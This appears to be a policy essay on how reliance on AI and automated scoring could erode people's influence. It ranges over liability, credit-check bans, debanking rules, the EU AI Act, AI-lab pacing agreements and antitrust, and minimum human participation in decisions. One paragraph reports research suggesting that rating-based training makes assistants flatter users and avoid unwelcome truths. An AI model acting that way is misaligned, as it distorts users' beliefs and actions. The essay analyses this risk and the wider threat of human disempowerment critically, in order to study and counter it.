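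Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who owned much of the country at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. However, those entrepreneurs were also people, and many of the aristocrats' descendants remained rich. The example shows that ownership doesn't preserve influence during rapid growth, but it is weak evidence that owners will become poor.

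The state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income instead. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make people depend on the state just when the state stopped depending on them. Someone who pays $10,000 a year in tax can withhold it, at some risk, but someone who receives $30,000 a year from the government has to worry that the government will withhold it. Alaskans would answer that they can vote against any politician who cuts their dividend.

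Votes are therefore the more important safeguard, but not everyone has a vote that counts. According to *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, 28 percent of the world's people (2.3 billion of 8.2 billion) lived in democracies in 2024, down from 52 percent (3.9 billion of 7.5 billion) in 2016. AI assistants were not widely used for most of that period, so people can evidently lose their votes for other reasons.

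Where elections continue, politicians may still rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. In the RAND model's terms, voters would remain a decisive coalition but lose control of the agenda. They could remove a government that legislated badly, but it would be harder for them to notice a good law that no adviser had proposed.

### Whether AI would warn people

If AI systems do what their users want, they could also warn those users that they are losing influence and help them respond. This objection accepts that institutions will need people less, but rejects the step to the sixth premise because people would not let the process continue. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a hypothetical legislature in which millions of personal AIs, each trained on one person's beliefs and preferences, debate and vote. People could still vote directly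 on the issues they cared about most. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend research on AI delegates that represent people's interests.

A warning alone doesn't change anyone's incentives. An honest assistant would still have to advise each of the two lenders in the earlier example to monitor its customers. But AI might also let the lenders enforce an agreement not to monitor. Suppose each lender agrees to pay a fine of 3 if it monitors customers, and lets an AI auditor inspect its systems and report only whether it does. Neither lender then has a reason to monitor. If its rival doesn't monitor, a lender earns 9 by monitoring and 10 by not monitoring. If its rival does, it earns 4 by monitoring and 5 by not monitoring.

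This works because both lenders lose from the race. But if replacing workers with AI makes a company's owners richer, their assistant can serve them faithfully by telling them to go ahead. The workers' assistants may tell the workers to resist and help them organise. Each AI would be doing what its user wanted, and the result would depend on which side had more power. Kulveit and colleagues conclude for similar reasons that it isn't enough to make individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions.

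Companies use customers' ratings to train assistants, which may also make the assistants less likely to tell people things they don't want to hear. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions. A company could train its assistant to challenge people more, but it might then get lower ratings and lose some customers to a rival whose assistant agreed with them.

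## Who is responsible and which remedies address which cause

Suppose Joan Petrie tries to find out who is to blame for the three fraud flags that followed her honest insurance claim. The insurer's software made an ordinary mistake, and the bank and the employer acted on a warning they had reason to take seriously. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

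Each institution could also truthfully say that its flag made no difference. If the insurer removed its flag, the other two would still count against her. None of the three is therefore liable under a test based on whether she would have avoided the harm without that institution's flag. In a simpler case, where two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone, American courts usually hold both people liable. But an insurer whose software flags 5 percent of honest customers may have taken as much care as anyone could reasonably expect.

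### A customer on the wrong list

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer in California. The dealer refused to sell it to him because his credit report carried a warning that his name matched one on a Treasury list of terrorists and other criminals. He wasn't on the list. TransUnion, the credit bureau that supplied the warning, had compared only first and last names.

Ramirez sued TransUnion for failing to take reasonable care, and a jury awarded him and 8,184 other people more than $7,000 each. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that only 1,853 of them could claim damages for the false warning, because TransUnion had not sent the others' reports to any business. Liability for individual fault worked here because one company had made an obvious, easily avoided error. Ramirez had no such claim against the dealer, who risked a heavy penalty for selling to someone on the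 list but only a lost sale for refusing. If TransUnion had also checked birth dates and still made a rare mistake, Ramirez would probably have received nothing for the same harm.

Iris Marion Young, who described the structural injustice behind Sandy's housing troubles, argued that everyone whose actions help to produce an injustice shares a forward-looking duty to work with others to change the process behind it. The duty is greater for people who have more power over the process, benefit more from it, have a stronger interest in changing it or can organise more easily. Car dealers, for example, could use their trade association to press the bureaus for better matching. But under this duty nobody owes Ramirez anything in particular, and the dealers have no deadline for acting. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that people who keep neglecting such a duty must at some point be to blame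 for it, or the duty means little.

A third approach places duties on whoever can best prevent the harm, whether or not they are at fault. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should put costs on the party that can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose comparing birth dates would cost TransUnion $100,000 a year, while doing it by hand would cost each of 5,000 dealers $200 a year, or $1 million in total. The duty should then fall on TransUnion. In Joan's case, it might fall on whoever runs the shared fraud database, since they could record where each flag came from.

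This would protect the next person in Ramirez's position better than a lawsuit would, but institutions will rely more heavily on a vendor that must vouch for its data, and small vendors may be unable to afford the checks. Sometimes no vendor can see the whole problem either. If Joan's landlord, bank and insurer each buy from a different company, only a regulator could discover the combined effect, and it would need access to all of their records about her. Young's account is most useful when nobody is responsible under the other two, as with Sandy's housing shortage.

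### Bans on using information

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 is the clearest American attempt to stop unraveling. It forbids health insurers and most employers from asking for or using people's genetic information, so a healthy applicant gains nothing by volunteering a clean test result. It doesn't apply to life or long-term care insurance, where insurers worry that customers will know more about their own risks than the insurers do. The economist Emily Oster and colleagues found in 2010 that people with the gene for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance.

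Insurers can withstand such a ban more easily when the condition is rare. Suppose carriers of a gene each cost $200,000 more to insure and are five times as likely to buy cover. If one person in 10,000 carries the gene, a ban on using tests adds about $80 to the cost of each policy. If one person in 100 carries it, the ban adds about $7,600, and many healthy people will stop buying.

State limits on employers' credit checks have had mixed results. Robert Clifford and Daniel Shoag found that employment rose in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores. But employers also began asking for more education and experience, and Black workers did relatively worse. Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson estimated that the bans reduced the rate at which Black jobseekers found work by roughly 7 to 15 percent. Black workers hired after a ban were also more likely to lose the job.

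A ban on credit checks can hurt the people it is meant to help if employers have no other good way of judging them. Suppose an employer hires anyone who seems at least 80 percent likely to be reliable. It interviews 100 people from a group but learns almost nothing from the interviews, perhaps because the interviewers misread them. Seventy of the 100 are reliable. Sixty pass a credit check, and 54 of them are reliable, so the employer hires all 60. It rejects the other 40, although 16 of them are reliable. If the state bans the check, each applicant seems 70 percent likely to be reliable, and the employer hires none of them. The ban doesn't help the 16 reliable people with bad credit, and it keeps the other 54 reliable people from being hired.

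This explanation requires credit reports to contain some information about workers, and the psychologists Wu and Nelson cite found none. The rise in job losses after the bans suggests the reports do contain a little. Joan would still probably gain from a ban, because she interviews well and has one bad entry. Leora Friedberg and colleagues found that unemployed people with recent money troubles found work faster in states with a ban.

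Enforcing these bans takes little central power, because an agency only has to examine one employer when a rejected applicant complains. But nobody could have discovered the harm to Black jobseekers without records of applicants' race, so a government that wants to know whether its privacy law works may have to collect more data.

### Duties to serve

A duty to serve most directly addresses the one-sided penalties that lead banks to refuse good customers. In the earlier example, a bank earned $200 a year from each account and expected to pay $500 in penalties on each. If the law fined it $400 for each customer it refused, it would keep all 1,000 accounts and lose $300,000 a year on them. It would then have a strong incentive to raise fees or make the accounts so inconvenient that people left.

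Changing the penalty would address the cause. If the law reduced the fine from $500,000 to $150,000 for banks that had made reasonable checks, the expected cost would fall to $150 per account, and the bank would earn $50 on each. But a bank facing a smaller fine may also catch fewer criminals.

The American fair-access measures mostly impose duties. Greenberg Traurig's *Federal and State Efforts Intensify Focus on ‘Debanking’*, a law firm's survey, describes the presidential order of August 2025, under which banks should base decisions on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". The Small Business Administration told more than 5,000 lenders to offer renewed access to customers they had dropped for political reasons, and to report on this by January 2026. Florida, Tennessee and Idaho have their own laws. Florida's law forbids banks to refuse anyone because of politics, religion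 or any factor that is not "quantitative, impartial, and risk-based", and requires them to attest every year, under penalty of perjury, that they comply.

These rules help a coal company that a bank finds distasteful. They do much less for a charity that sends money to Somalia, because a bank that expects to lose $300 a year on the charity's account has a quantitative, impartial and risk-based reason to close it. The OCC, which supervises national banks, comes closer to addressing the charity's problem by reviewing how it supervises banks' compliance with anti-money-laundering law.

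Tennessee and Idaho also let customers demand the reasons for a refusal. Idaho's law makes an exception where other laws prohibit disclosure, as federal law does for suspicious activity reports. The restaurant owner who deposits $9,600 every Monday might therefore ask for an explanation and not learn that the bank had reported the deposits as suspicious.

Fair-access rules could also increase monitoring, because banks would have to collect enough data to prove that each refusal rests on individual risk. The rules give the government more say over whom banks serve, and an administration that can punish banks for dropping gun makers has much of the power it would need to favour its allies. A narrow duty, such as providing the basic payment account guaranteed by European Union law, leaves officials less discretion because it covers all legal residents.

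### Chance and appeal

Kyle Behm kept getting rejected for jobs. Hedden and Raghavan recount that he eventually learned the firms were all using the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to mark him down because of a mental health condition. The philosopher Kathleen Creel proposes that firms add some randomness to such decisions. She argues that people whom a shared system shuts out everywhere could reasonably reject it if a cheap alternative would shut out fewer people.

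Banks could leave fewer people without an account by accepting some applicants at random. In the earlier example, ten banks relied on one report and all refused the same 100 people. If each bank instead accepted 10 percent of those people at random, the chance of being refused by all ten would be 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so about 65 of the 100 would get an account. The banks would have to draw separately, because one shared draw would leave 90 people without an account.

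Random selection costs lenders more than it costs employers. In hiring, it only changes who gets the job, which may be fairer if it stops the same people from being rejected every time. In the earlier example with 100 borrowers, the lenders refused 30, a third of whom would have defaulted, and lending to one of those 30 at random loses $233 on average. A lender that did this alone would also attract everyone its competitors had refused, so a large programme would need a rule that bound every lender, though a few random loans may be worthwhile for what the lender learns from them.

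An appeal could help people like Behm more directly, if they know what happened to them. European data protection law gives people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A customer can then challenge the score with the bureau instead of persuading each lender separately.

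There is some evidence that appeals correct records. In the Federal Trade Commission's study of errors in credit reports, about four in five people who disputed an item had their report changed in some way. But researchers had helped them find the errors, and most people have no such help. Human review of automated decisions has worked less well. The legal scholar Ben Green examined policies that require it in government and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to carry out the review those policies call for.

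Some critics of monoculture would ban any one company's algorithm from dominating hiring or lending. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect, because there is only one ranking to examine. Regulators might therefore prefer to approve one well-tested algorithm and require everyone to use it. They would then control who could get a loan anywhere in the country, and their mistakes would be as hard to escape as a dominant vendor's.

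### Purpose limits and early deletion

Rules about linked data can limit how people use it or how long it is kept. New Hampshire requires police to delete licence-plate scans within three minutes unless the plate matches one they are looking for. The cameras can still detect a stolen car as it passes, but nobody can look up where a driver went last month. Flock's standard retention period is seven days.

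If police delete license plate scans early, detectives who learn of a murder two days later can't check which cars were nearby. Early deletion also doesn't prevent live alerts. If immigration agents put a plate on a watch list, a camera can report the car within seconds.

A purpose limit can forbid that use. European data protection law generally bars organisations from using data in ways incompatible with the purpose they collected it for. But a purpose limit works only if officers give honest reasons for their searches, so someone has to audit the searches. A national auditor would hold a record of every driver the police had looked up. Local audits avoid creating that central record, though San Diego failed for months to notice who could search its records. Deletion requires much less trust, because even a hostile future government can't search data that no longer exists.

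### The European ban on social scoring

The European Union's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, goes further than a purpose limit by banning one kind of linked judgement outright. Article 5(1)(c) covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on personal characteristics that the system knows, infers or predicts. Selling or using such a system is illegal if the score leads to either of two kinds of harmful treatment:

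- treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from
- treatment that is unjustified, or out of proportion to the behaviour or how serious it was.

The ban has applied to companies as well as governments since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It still permits ordinary credit scores and car insurance priced on how people drive. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an insurer may charge a monitored driver more for speeding if the increase is proportionate. One example of a violation in the guidelines is an insurer using unrelated data about a customer's bank spending to price life insurance.

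If Joan lived in Europe, the lender that refused her a loan because of her missed payments would probably not violate the ban. A car insurer that raised her premium because of them would be at greater legal risk, since it would have to show that bill payment and car insurance are related contexts. Both could also argue that a simple scoring formula is not an AI system. A larger gap is that the ban applies to one score and the treatment it leads to. If four institutions each used a separate score and treated her proportionately, all four could comply, even if the combined penalty was far out of proportion to one missed bill.

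Enforcement of the EU's AI Act has barely begun. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office and national authorities started enforcing it on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the requests concerned safety, copyright and training data. National authorities are responsible for most other systems, including a bank's. They were slow to start. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that by March, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states. Denmark was further along. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*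 (2026) announced in September that the country's regulator had completed its first inspections for banned practices.

The act also classes AI systems for hiring and credit scoring as high-risk, which will bring duties such as human oversight. Those duties would matter more to most rejected applicants than the ban does, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. Until then, companies have fewer obligations, and regulators have less reason to collect files on how every bank and employer makes decisions. A narrow ban gives the state less control over ordinary decisions than a licensing system would, which is an argument for keeping the ban narrow.

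### Races and competition law

None of these rules helps much against a race dynamic. Institutions caught in one need to agree to stop, but competition law often forbids such agreements between competitors. AI developers faced this problem in 2026.

In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of that automation, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, welcomes the letter and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. By one count he quotes, the signers included about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's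 and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's, so the letter is better evidence of what some prominent insiders think than of what the workforce thinks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, the same game that the two lenders were in.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators employee-like access and called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day.

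Six days later, four people who pay for these companies' chatbots sued all four companies, arguing that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself and object only to an agreement to do so. But if the companies are in a race, none of them can slow down alone without falling behind. The case was continuing in mid-November, when the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from it (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

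The plaintiffs' suspicion has a sound basis in economics. Two petrol stations that both charge low prices are also in a prisoner's dilemma, and both would like an agreement to raise prices. Competition law exists to prevent such agreements, because drivers benefit from the low prices. An agreement between AI developers to slow down might likewise raise all of their profits, for instance by cutting their spending on computing. Their accounts would look much the same whether the agreement had spared the public a disaster or only delayed better products. Whether the agreement is justified depends on its effect on outsiders, which is the hardest part for a court to measure.

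Critics also question the motives of the companies making these requests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic is winning it. The leading company has the most to gain if everyone slows down together. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies request regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. The article adds that OpenAI's chief lobbyist thought the companies needed no waiver to discuss safety, and that they had already been doing so for weeks.

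It is legally much easier for AI companies to discuss safety with each other than to agree on how fast to develop AI. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 federal policy statement lets competitors share technical information about cyber threats, and that the same reasoning could cover dangerous flaws in AI models. Release dates, investment and the pace of development are closer to what companies compete on. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that existing law on joint research only partially protects agreements about pace.

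The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the country's largest business lobby, put the question to antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which an engineers' society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering was dangerous, but the court refused to weigh safety against competition in that way. This expert preferred guidance partly because an agency can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

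Guidance would probably be enough for sharing warnings about dangerous models. It is a weak basis for a joint slowdown because it describes only what the agencies will do. Courts may find it persuasive, but subscribers can still sue.

Legislation can set the same limits for all companies, so they don't have to agree on limits among themselves. Amodei moved toward this approach in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and limit how fast AI may improve itself. He still opposed a pause. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they would not restrain themselves.

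A government that sets the pace of AI would hold a great deal of power over it. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi's blog post on the open letter, supports pacing but concedes that it means giving some group a way to steer part of the world's future, and that there are reasons to worry about this. Large companies could also shape the rules to their own advantage. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from aicentral, warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether a competitor's model passes it. Placing evaluators inside a few very large developers is still very different from monitoring the public, but the danger would grow if enforcement came to require checks on everyone who owns a powerful computer.

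### Minimum levels of human participation

A speed limit would give people more time but would not by itself keep them in charge. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in democratic government, military uses of AI and critical infrastructure. The minimums would apply to the decisive coalitions in their model.

Such a rule could be weak or strong. A weak rule might require at least one human vote for any decision to pass. On a committee of two people and three AI systems that decides by majority vote, the two people could then block anything by voting together, but they couldn't pass anything without an AI system's support, including a motion to remove the AI systems. A strong rule would require that people can always decide by themselves, which on a committee of five means at least three human members. The strong rule matters more if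 the aim is to let people reverse course.

Neither rule guarantees that the people understand what they are voting on. Moon and Boudreaux therefore also recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires people who still have the skills. The US Naval Academy did something similar when it resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, about a decade after dropping it, partly in case satellite navigation failed. A benefits office could process claims by hand for one week a year and publish how many it got wrong.

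Human participation takes time, so competition would gradually reduce it unless the rule applied to all competitors. That is easier to arrange for a country's courts or power grids than for its army, whose rivals are foreign. No government has yet tried such a threshold on a large enough scale to show whether it works.

A president who personally approved every decision would satisfy a rule that required only a human vote. Officials who held the reserved seats could also use the rule to resist being replaced by other people, not just by software. A threshold protects the public only if it requires several people who can refuse independently, and if voters or courts can remove them.
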